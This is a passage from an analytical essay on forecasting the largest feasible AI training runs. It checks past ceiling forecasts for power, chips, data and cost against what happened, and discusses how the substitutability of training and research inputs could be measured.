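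Other omissions involve people's decisions more than hardware. Regulators might block a project, or a company might refuse to stop serving customers. Transformer cites an estimate that serving users takes 44 percent of OpenAI's computing. Whether these decisions belong in the forecast depends on what it is meant to estimate, since a company that chooses to serve customers could have carried out the larger run instead.

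Cautious inputs make the minimum too low. Epoch AI limited power to utilities' forecasts, left out synthetic data, assumed that 4-bit training would not be useful, and considered only electricity in the United States. It mentions that developers might prefer other countries, and that China installed over a terawatt of generating capacity in a decade.

If the right median for power were twice as high, the chance of a 2 × 10²⁹ run would rise from 32 to 42 percent. If all four medians were twice as high, the median of the minimum would be almost exactly 2 × 10²⁹. Epoch AI's figure could therefore be right even if it is the smallest of four medians, provided that Epoch's caution cancels the merge bias. But there is no reason to expect the two effects to be the same size. Caution about each input also doesn't guarantee a cautious overall estimate. If each of four independent ceilings has an 80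 percent chance of being higher than its estimate, the chance that all four are higher is only 41 percent.

### A procedure for a combined forecast

1. Define the run being forecast, including the date, the maximum length, and either a fixed number of tokens per parameter or a target for the loss.

2. List the limits, and add one for anything overlooked. Its distribution will be a guess, but leaving it out amounts to assuming that the list is complete.

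3. Give every underlying quantity a distribution centered on the best estimate, with no margin for safety. Try more than one shape. When Van Slyke used the same low, middle and high estimates with three different shapes, the average project duration came out at 67, 72 and 78, although the same tasks remained the most critical.

4. Draw shared quantities, such as the budget and chip efficiency, once per simulated future and use them in every ceiling they affect. Model crises as separate events, and use a copula only for relationships whose cause is unclear.

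5. In each simulated future, let the developer choose the length of the run, the sites, the sources of power and the division of the budget, using only what a real developer would know at the time. Charge any compute or money spent on relieving one shortage against the supply available for the rest of the run.

6. Take the smallest ceiling in each simulated future, and only then calculate the median. About 10,000 draws are enough to estimate a probability to within one percentage point, by Van Slyke's calculation.

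7. Report the chance of reaching the target size and each input's chance of being the smallest, along with the median. Then repeat the simulation with the leftover correlations set to zero and to one. If the answer hardly changes, there is little point in estimating them more precisely.

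## How past ceiling forecasts compare with what happened

Some forecasts of what would limit AI training are now old enough to check. A wrong forecast is evidence for joint optimization only if developers got past the predicted limit by substituting one input for another. If the forecast was wrong because supply grew faster than expected, because it started from a wrong number, or because developers wanted something else, a joint optimization with the same assumptions would have been wrong too.

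### A trend that could not last

Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, asked how long the compute used in the largest training runs could keep doubling every 3.4 months (more than elevenfold a year), the rate OpenAI had measured in 2018. They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years, and perhaps already had.

Their main argument was cost. The table follows the trend at the cloud prices of 2021.

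| Date | Cost of the largest run | Comparable expense |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | $450 million | – |
| October 2022 | $3.5 billion | The National Ignition Facility, a fusion laboratory |
| May 2023 | $13 billion | The search for the Higgs boson |
| October 2024 | $450 billion | A year of the Apollo program, as a share of GDP |
| June 2026 | Over $20 trillion | The entire US economy |

Cheaper computing would hardly have helped. If prices halved every two years, the last date would move only to May 2027.

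Lohn and Musser's estimate based on chip supply was similar. They estimated that data centers received 35 million AI chips a year. By December 2025, the trend would have required three years' worth of those chips, all working on one model for three years, which comes to about 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP. They also thought that congestion in communication between chips was arguably the main obstacle to larger models, but gave no date for that limit. They did not count power or the supply of text as limits, and mentioned energy only in an endnote that was mostly about carbon emissions. Two years later, Epoch AI considered power the tightest limit.

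The prediction that training compute would not keep growing elevenfold a year was correct. That trend implied a run of about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2021, but the first known run above 10²⁶ FLOP was for Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025. Since 2020, growth has been about fivefold a year.

Probably none of their limits caused the slowdown. In 2020, GPT-3 was already less than a fifth of the size the trend predicted, and training it probably cost less than $5 million. The trend may have been too steep. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* puts the doubling time since the start of deep learning at six months. If costs started at Lohn and Musser's low estimate for GPT-3, $1.65 million, and doubled every six months, a training run would cost as much as US GDP in about 2032 instead of 2026.

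The chip estimate was much further off but mattered less. Lohn and Musser assumed that Nvidia supplied 28 million data center chips a year, and warned that this was probably too high. According to Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030*, Nvidia reportedly shipped 2.64 million in 2022. When demand grows elevenfold a year, a tenfold error in supply changes the date of hitting the ceiling by less than a year. The forecast date can therefore depend more on the growth rate than on the ceiling.

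Engineers managed the congestion in data traffic between chips. Lohn and Musser's example of a difficult run used 4,480 chips. Meta later trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 faster chips, using its own software to pass data between them, and OpenAI probably used at least 40,000 for GPT-4.5. These larger runs relied more on better technology than on substitution, although developers also paid for faster connections.

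### Running out of good text

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos and colleagues (2022) predicted that developers would probably exhaust the stock of high-quality text before 2026. They expected lower-quality text to run out between 2030 and 2050. In a 2024 revision, they predicted that training sets would match the whole stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032.

The revision reflected developers' findings that carefully filtered web pages could work as well as books and other curated sources, and that language models could learn from the same text several times. Epoch AI's 2024 model therefore started from the whole indexed web.

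The 2022 deadline has passed and training runs have kept growing, but good text may well have become scarce. OpenAI has paid publishers such as *The Atlantic* and *Time* for their text, and Reflection repeated some of its text when it trained Beam in 2026. Developers would have had less reason to do either if they had more text than they could use.

This forecast offers the best evidence for substitution. Developers used web pages in place of curated text, extra passes over existing text in place of new text, and reinforcement learning to turn compute into training material. In 2025 Epoch AI argued that reasoning training could let compute keep growing even if human-provided data grew much more slowly than before.

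But the forecast also had a wrong input, because Villalobos and colleagues had classed some web text as low-quality when it was already good enough to train on. Counting that text would have made the forecast date later, even without a model of trade-offs.

It is too early to judge the 2024 revision. The largest known training sets that year had about 15 trillion tokens, 3 percent of the 500 trillion on the indexed web. If they keep growing 2.7-fold a year, they will reach that total in early 2028. If they only double each year, as they would if compute grew fourfold a year and the number of tokens per parameter stayed fixed, they will reach it in 2029.

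### Epoch AI's 2024 model, run for 2026

Epoch AI notes that its model for 2030 also works for earlier years. The next table gives rough central estimates for the end of 2026, assuming a six-month run by one developer with 26 percent of the available power or chips.

| Limit | Implied supply | Largest run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 10 gigawatts for AI in the United States | 3 × 10²⁸ |
| Chips | 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide | 6.5 × 10²⁸ |
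| Data | About a quarter less than in 2030 | 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Latency | About the same as in 2030 | 2 × 10³¹ |

The power figure is based on assumed annual growth of 15 percent in American data centers and 8 percent in ordinary internet services. The chip figure starts from about 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the beginning of 2024 and adds 2 million that year, with output growing 61 percent annually and chips getting 44 percent faster.

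**Chips.** Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The table gives that amount for the end of 2026. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that computing capacity has since grown 2.6-fold in a year, which would bring the total to about 50 million by the end of 2026.

The assumed growth rate was close to the actual one, but the starting point was too low. The starting figure of 2 million covered only Nvidia's H100s, while chipmakers added nearly 5 million H100-equivalents in 2024. It left out Google's chips, for example, which have become a large part of the supply. Broadcom, which helps Google design them, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Epoch AI's full simulation estimated production from wafer capacity, so it may have come closer than this rough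 version.

Another forecast based on supply chains has done better so far. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicted that the world's stock would grow tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027, to 100 million H100-equivalents. Its growth rate implies about 18 million at the end of 2025 and 41 million at the end of 2026. It had the advantage of starting a year later.

**Power.** OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data center capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI estimates was 10 to 15 percent of the AI computing in operation. If other companies' chips were about as efficient, the world total was 13 to 19 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72 percent of AI computing since 2022 has ended up in the United States, which gives 9 to 14 gigawatts there. As a partial check, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that about 15 million H100-equivalents would draw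 over 10 gigawatts worldwide, before counting servers and cooling. Power for AI therefore also reached the level implied for 2026 about a year early.

Epoch AI expected a single campus to have 1 to 5 gigawatts of power by 2030. New Carlisle, an Amazon site in Indiana that Anthropic uses, has about 1.1 gigawatts. According to Epoch AI, it grew to roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents in March 2026. If the largest campus's power capacity keeps doubling every ten months, it will reach 5 gigawatts in early 2028.

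Both power and chips became more plentiful over the following two years than the 2024 model predicted. Because both errors were in the same direction, they provide little evidence about whether developers can substitute one for the other.

### The gap below the ceiling

The largest known run, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is one-sixtieth of the power ceiling in the table, and that ceiling was probably too low. Even the growth trend that Epoch AI used in 2024 would give about 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP by late 2026.

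The true record may be higher. Epoch AI has had little information about the training of closed models since early 2025, and many of its estimates are rough. For example, it puts Claude Opus 4 between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and labels its central figure speculative.

A training run above the forecast ceiling would show that the ceiling was wrong, as would measurements showing that the supply differed from the forecast. A smaller run is weaker evidence because perhaps nobody wanted to go higher, so it would not show that the ceiling was wrong. To conclude that the ceiling had limited the run, a forecaster would need evidence that a developer had tried a larger one and could not get enough power, chips or data.

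Competing uses for chips explain much of the gap. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the power used for AI was split roughly equally among training, experiments and serving users. The final run's share appears to be even smaller, since final runs took less than a tenth of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024. According to Transformer, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas said on a podcast that developers want to be sure of their algorithms before committing to a large run.

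Newer figures show how much computing the laboratories have, but not how they divide it. Epoch AI's estimates for five leading developers combine research, training and serving. But user demand is clearly growing. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and its spending on computing and infrastructure reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. Over the past year, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold, much faster than its raw computing power, as hardware became better suited to the task.

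Developers must choose between reserving all their chips for one very large training run and using some of them in other ways. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 data center could complete a run far larger than Grok 4's, but the company agreed to rent part of it, and all of the older Colossus 1, to Anthropic, a competitor, for up to $15 billion a year.

Epoch AI's 2024 model also overestimated the largest company's share of the world's chips. It assumed a third, but by the end of 2025 Google, still the largest owner, had about a quarter. Probably less than half of Google's chips went to Google DeepMind, the division that trains its leading models. However, Google could in principle take chips back from its cloud customers for a huge run, so a quarter is the better figure for a ceiling. A run using four-fifths of Google's chips would use 20 percent of the world's supply instead of 26 percent.

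### Substitution or faster supply

In the power forecast, substitution can be hard to tell from faster supply because the answer depends on how the input is defined. A company that installs its own gas turbines has substituted for electricity from the grid, which counts as evidence for joint optimization. But the turbines don't count as such evidence if the input is defined as electricity from any source, because the company has then simply increased the supply.

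The data forecast has the same problem. Web pages count as a substitute for books if the input is defined as curated text, but as additional supply if it is defined as text in general. A forecaster therefore needs to define each input before checking how well a method did. Otherwise, a supporter of joint optimization can attribute every miss to substitution, and a supporter of separate ceilings can attribute the same miss to unexpected growth in supply.

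The turbine and web page examples support counting every source of an input before taking the smallest ceiling, which is a more limited kind of joint optimization than a smooth formula covering all four inputs. They don't show that developers can trade off power against chips, or data against power.

Chip efficiency may be another case of substitution. The record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months and the record for power every ten, so computing per watt at the largest sites has grown about 43 percent a year. In 2024, Epoch AI assumed growth of 28 percent a year. If that difference lasted six years, it would nearly double the power ceiling.

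Most of the difference probably comes from Epoch AI's choice of data, though scarce power may also have pushed developers toward more efficient chips. Epoch AI based its 28 percent figure on a broad group of chips used since 2010. It later found that efficiency improved 26 percent a year for such a group but 40 percent a year for the leading AI chips.

The cost forecast is harder to classify because developers never tested it. At Lohn and Musser's 2021 prices, training Grok 4 would have cost about $2.6 billion, less than the National Ignition Facility. Companies have spent far more on computing in total, and OpenAI alone budgeted about $50 billion for 2026. Investors could afford this spending, but companies chose not to put it all into one run.

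Funding could still run out. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. But Epoch AI also reported in June that five large technology companies were on track to spend more on buildings and equipment than their operations generate in cash in the third quarter of 2026.

### Why 2030 is still open

Most of Epoch AI's 2025 projections for 2030 extend existing trends rather than calculate ceilings. In *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds* (2025), the cost of the largest cluster depends on the scenario. The other projections come from *AI in 2030* and from a forecast made with the Electric Power Research Institute.

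| Quantity | Projection for 2030 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Largest run | 1,000 times the leading models of 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) |
| Power for that run | 4 to 16 gigawatts | 1.1 gigawatts at New Carlisle |
| Cost of the largest cluster | $200 billion, with a range of $30 billion to $1 trillion | $35 billion at New Carlisle |
| Power for AI worldwide | More than 100 gigawatts is plausible | Tens of gigawatts |
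| Growth in installed computing | 2.3-fold a year | 2.6-fold |

The low scenario for cost, in which disappointing progress keeps investment in the largest cluster at $30 billion, already looks too low. Investment in New Carlisle has reached $35 billion, though that figure may include buildings as well as hardware.

Extending each trend separately can also produce impossible combinations. When Epoch AI added up the power that all its projected training runs would need in 2030, the total was unreasonably high in two of the three scenarios, so it lowered the investment figures. Such an adjustment is a simple way to make separate forecasts consistent without estimating an elasticity.

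The 2025 projections may be more ambitious than the 2024 ceilings. A thousand times Grok 4's training compute would be 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP. At the efficiency Epoch AI expected for 2030, a six-month run of that size would need about 17 gigawatts, twice the central estimate of what one developer could obtain. Epoch AI has since raised its estimate of the power supply for AI in the United States from 30 gigawatts to more than 50, which would lift the central power ceiling to about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

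Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute by the start of 2027. That date is close, but the projection will be hard to score because the range of compute estimates for some models, such as Claude Opus 4, includes the threshold.

A forecast of what will be feasible in 2030 is even harder to judge in 2026. If training compute grows fivefold a year from Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, runs would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in early 2029, or in late 2029 if it grows fourfold. If nobody completes such a run by 2030, forecasters will still have to find out whether anyone tried. Epoch AI gave 80 percent intervals for its ceilings, so a single result outside one of them would not show that the method was bad.

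Past growth is also a poor guide to future growth because some of it came from leading developers taking a larger share of the world's chips. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 percent of the world's computing supply and quadruple their computing every year, while the world's supply triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029, about when natural text runs out. If that is right, the limits will start to matter just after the period for which forecasters have evidence.

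## What would be needed to measure the elasticity

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published estimate of how easily power, chips, data and latency can replace one another in a training run. The nearest estimate concerns the tradeoff in AI research between hiring more researchers and giving them more computing power for experiments.

### Researchers and research compute

For *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu collected figures on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. If a company buys the cheapest mix of inputs and its research follows a CES function, then

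ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

K is the compute used for research, H the number of staff, w the average wage and r the price of compute. The slope of the line is σ.

The slope came out at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which would make compute and researchers very good substitutes. But leading models keep growing, and an experiment may have to grow with them to teach researchers anything useful. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, in which the input is the number of experiments near the size of the company's largest runs. This adds a term for training compute:

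ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) × ln(training compute) + constant

Now σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18.

A made-up example shows how the same history can give two such different answers. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, while a company's research compute and its largest training run both grow 1,000-fold and its staff grows tenfold. Compute per employee has risen 100-fold after a tenfold fall in price, so σ is 2. But an experiment the size of the largest run now needs 1,000 times as much compute, so it costs 100 times as much relative to wages. The company can run the same number of these experiments as before, but it has ten times as many employees. Experiments per employee have therefore fallen tenfold after a 100-fold rise in price, so σ is 0.5.

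A negative σ would mean that companies use relatively more of an input when it becomes relatively more expensive, which no company minimizing its costs would do. The estimate of −0.10 is less than one standard error below zero, so σ is probably small and could be zero, as under fixed proportions. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for the guesswork in their data, the standard error rose to 0.42, which makes the result compatible with even a σ of 0.7.

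They also repeated both regressions with different data. The table gives σ, with standard errors in parentheses.

| Data | Compute as the input | Frontier-sized experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

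Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. But an elasticity of 0.89 is below 1, so with equal weights and fixed compute, progress could reach at most about 325 times its current speed. An elasticity of 2.58 implies no such limit.

The data on research compute are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report, which said that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which they co-wrote a year later, calls their earlier findings inconclusive and cites an estimate that OpenAI used far more compute for experiments than for final training runs in 2024. An error of the same size every year would affect only the constant, but a ratio that changed over time would bias the estimate of σ.

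The fixed ratio is especially problematic for the second version because it makes the number of frontier-sized experiments the same in every company and year. The regression then measures only whether headcount responds to prices at a given level of training compute.

### How hard is the bottleneck?

Before this estimate, people arguing about AI research borrowed a σ of about 0.7 from manufacturing. *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2014) derived it by studying how American factories combine capital and labor. With equal weights on researchers and compute, it implies that an unlimited number of brilliant AI researchers could speed up progress only five- or sixfold without more compute.

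Forethought's Tom Davidson argued in April 2025 that this limit is implausibly low. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times faster if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee. That improvement alone would use up the entire gain the limit allows. Abundant researchers could also design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and learn more from small ones, options with no equivalent in a washing machine factory. Davidson concluded that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, a mild bottleneck that would matter only after research labor had grown by several orders of magnitude.

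A critic objected that history already rules out a low σ. By a rough count, compute for experiments has grown by eight orders of magnitude since 2012, and the number of researchers by three or four. If both inputs matter equally today, a σ of 0.7 implies that 1 percent more researchers in 2012 would have sped up progress by only about 0.02 percent. Few people who remember the field in 2012 would say that extra researchers made so little difference.

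Davidson accepted this as an argument against low values of σ when the input is raw compute, but thought it was weaker when the input is frontier-sized experiments. The number of such experiments has changed much less than raw compute has, and Davidson guessed that the ratio of researchers to experiments had risen about tenfold, after allowing for duplicated effort. At a σ of about 0.7, a shift of that size would reduce the benefit of 1 percent more researchers from 0.5 to 0.3 percent, a noticeable drop but far from eliminating the benefit.

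This reply is hard to reconcile with Davidson's original article, which argues that the world can now run far fewer frontier-sized experiments than it could ten years ago, but that progress has not slowed. If that is right, such experiments may not be an essential input.

Either way, the debate is about inputs to research, so a forecaster could not use a precise σ for researchers and compute to determine whether a developer can make up for missing electricity with extra chips.

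### One equation, two unknowns

Suppose someone did collect yearly figures on chips and power from every large developer. The obvious regression would still fail, because technology changes while prices do. For a CES function,

ln(chips/power) = σ × ln(price of power/price of chips) + (1 − σ) × ln(b) + constant

where b is the productivity of power relative to that of chips. It rises when engineers find ways to save electricity.

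Suppose that over five years power becomes twice as expensive relative to chips, and developers end up running twice as many chips per megawatt. They may have responded to the price, with σ = 1, or they may have been unable to respond, with σ = 0, while new chips came to need half as much power, doubling b. If b has doubled, every value of σ fits these figures perfectly. More years of data would not help, since each year adds another unknown value of b.

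Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez (1978), in *Measurement of the elasticity of factor substitution and bias of technical change*, proved the general result that a history of output, inputs and the value of one more unit of each input is not enough to distinguish substitution between inputs from technical change that favors one input.

The usual solution is to assume that b grows at a steady rate. Grossman and Oberfield (2022), in *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*, object that nobody can test this assumption without already knowing σ. The assumed trend may also absorb companies' slow response to lasting price changes, leaving only their quick response to temporary ones. The resulting estimate of σ would be too low for a forecast several years ahead.

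Leon-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman (2010) are more optimistic. In *Identifying the Elasticity of Substitution with Biased Technical Change*, they used simulated data to find conditions under which economists can recover both σ and the technical change by fitting the production function together with the equations for the cheapest mix of inputs. This method needs a good measure of output, which exists for training runs (FLOP or loss) but not for a year of AI research. It also requires an assumption about how technology changes, and AI hardware has not improved at a steady rate.

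The more reliable solution is an instrument, something that changes the price or supply of one input for reasons unrelated to technology. Whitfill and Wu tried local wages for skilled workers, reasoning that pay in London or San Francisco affects what a laboratory must offer its staff but not how research works. The estimates barely changed, at 2.77 and 0.13. But local wages cannot isolate changes in the price of compute, and the AI industry may itself have raised wages in those cities.

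### What training experiments have measured

An experimenter can avoid the identification problem by setting the inputs directly and keeping the technology fixed. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) comes closest to doing this for several training inputs at once. It describes 80 combinations of data, model size and task difficulty for fine-tuning an image classifier, and its fitted formula also includes the number of training steps.

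| Pair of inputs | σ with 2 classes of image | σ with 500 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Data and training steps | 0.98 | 0.69 |
| Data and model size | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| Training steps and model size | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These values resemble the elasticity between parameters and text in the Chinchilla formula, partly because they come from a formula of the same type. That type of formula forces σ to lie between 0 and 1, so the experiment could not have shown that two inputs are very good substitutes.

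σ describes how the exchange rate between data and training steps changes as the mix changes, not the exchange rate itself. The paper, however, interprets its σ of 0.98 to mean that 1 percent more data can make up for 1 percent fewer training steps. By the paper's own performance figures, making up for 1 percent fewer steps would take about 2.3 percent more data with 2 classes and about 19 percent more with 500.

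*Characterizing Job Power Elasticity for Power-Flexible AI Training* (Colangelo, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test for power, using 131 short training runs on up to 32 Nvidia H200 chips, each limited to between 200 and 700 watts. Training always slowed by a smaller percentage than power fell. On average, the percentage drop in power was 1.1 to 2.7 times the percentage drop in speed, depending on the job, with a median of 1.27 for dense models. The limits slowed the chips' calculations but not their memory, so jobs that spent much of their time waiting for memory lost less speed.

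This means chips can replace a little power. If the ratio of 1.27 holds for a 30 percent power cut, each chip loses 24 percent of its speed. The same electricity can then run 43 percent more chips, and the larger group does about 9 percent more computation. A developer with plenty of spare chips could therefore raise a power ceiling of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP to about 2.2 × 10²⁹. The real gain would probably be smaller, because Colangelo and colleagues measured only the chips' own power, and extra chips also need networking and other equipment.

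The ratio of power lost to speed lost is not σ, but the full curve of speed against power would give it. Let g(z) be the speed of a chip that gets z watts, and suppose that doubling both chips and power doubles the computation. Then

σ = g′ × (g − z × g′) / (−z × g × g″)

where g′ is the slope of the curve and g″ the rate at which the slope changes. If speed were proportional to a fixed power of z, σ would be exactly 1. Colangelo and colleagues tried that curve and found that it fit poorly, which is evidence against a Cobb–Douglas function for chips and power. With measurements at only six power levels for small clusters and four for larger ones, the curvature g″ would be hard to estimate accurately.

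### Cutting one input at a time

In a fuller experiment, researchers would vary several inputs to a small training run, test every combination, and record both the FLOP completed by a deadline and the final loss. They could cap power, withhold some of the text, and switch off some chips. To imitate the latency of a much larger cluster, they could add an artificial delay to every exchange between chips.

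The cuts should be deep. The next table shows how much output remains when one of two equally weighted inputs falls and the other stays the same.

| σ | Input cut to a half | To a tenth | To a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 18% | 2% |
| 0.83 | 70% | 28% | 6% |
| 1 | 71% | 32% | 10% |

Halving an input can reveal fixed proportions but can hardly distinguish a σ of 0.83 from 1. Cutting the input to a hundredth can distinguish them, and it costs less than increasing the input a hundredfold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests randomly assigning researchers and compute to teams, using AI agents in place of people to save money, or asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The survey would be cheap, but managers' guesses about so small a change as a doubling would be too rough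 to estimate σ precisely.

The team would need to do each experiment twice, once keeping its original settings after the cut and once choosing a new model size, batch size and schedule. The difference between the results would show how much of the substitution comes from replanning, which distinguishes joint optimization from a minimum of fixed ceilings. The four inputs form six pairs, and σ for each pair depends on whether the other two inputs stay fixed or also adjust, so the researchers would have to report which they chose.

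Small runs can show how a developer would trade text against parameters, but not how long a company takes to replace a grid connection with gas turbines.

### Shortages as experiments

Real shortages could show that slower kind of substitution, provided that they affect some developers more than others.

Regional power shortages are the most promising case. Developers in different regions can buy much the same chips, so comparing regions in the same year removes most of the effect of better technology. *Measuring Energy-saving Technological Change* applies this approach to whole economies, following many countries and allowing each industry in each country its own trend. For AI, researchers could compare how many chips developers run per megawatt, how long they train and how often they split a run between sites.

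But companies choose where to build, and those whose plans need the most power will look for cheap electricity, so the best evidence would come from unexpected shortages, such as a drought that reduces hydroelectric output or a court ruling that stops a transmission line. Researchers would also need figures for individual runs. In American manufacturing, Oberfield and Raval found an elasticity of about 0.5 within the average plant but 0.7 for the whole sector, because customers also shift between plants. Regional totals for chips and power would mix the two effects in the same way.

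**Export controls on chips** restrict Chinese developers much more than American ones, for reasons of foreign policy rather than training technology. If other inputs are good substitutes for chips, Chinese developers should respond to a new restriction by shifting more than American developers do over the same months toward longer runs, larger numbers of older chips, or more data per unit of compute. But companies can stockpile chips before a rule takes effect or rent them abroad afterwards, so the actual shortage may be much smaller than the rule implies. Shortages also spur innovation, so the first year after a restriction would give a cleaner estimate of substitution than later years.

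**Memory prices** are harder to use because a price rise affects everyone. Researchers could compare developers who had fixed their prices in long contracts with those who had to pay the new price, or see whether buyers switched to chips with less memory. If the price rises because AI developers want more memory, it reflects their own plans and cannot serve as an instrument. A rise caused by a supply disruption, such as a fire at a memory factory, would be much more informative.

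All three designs need developers to disclose more than they do now. For each large run, researchers would need the number and type of chips, the power they drew, the length of the run, the amount of distinct text and the number of passes over it, and the prices the developer faced when it ordered the equipment.
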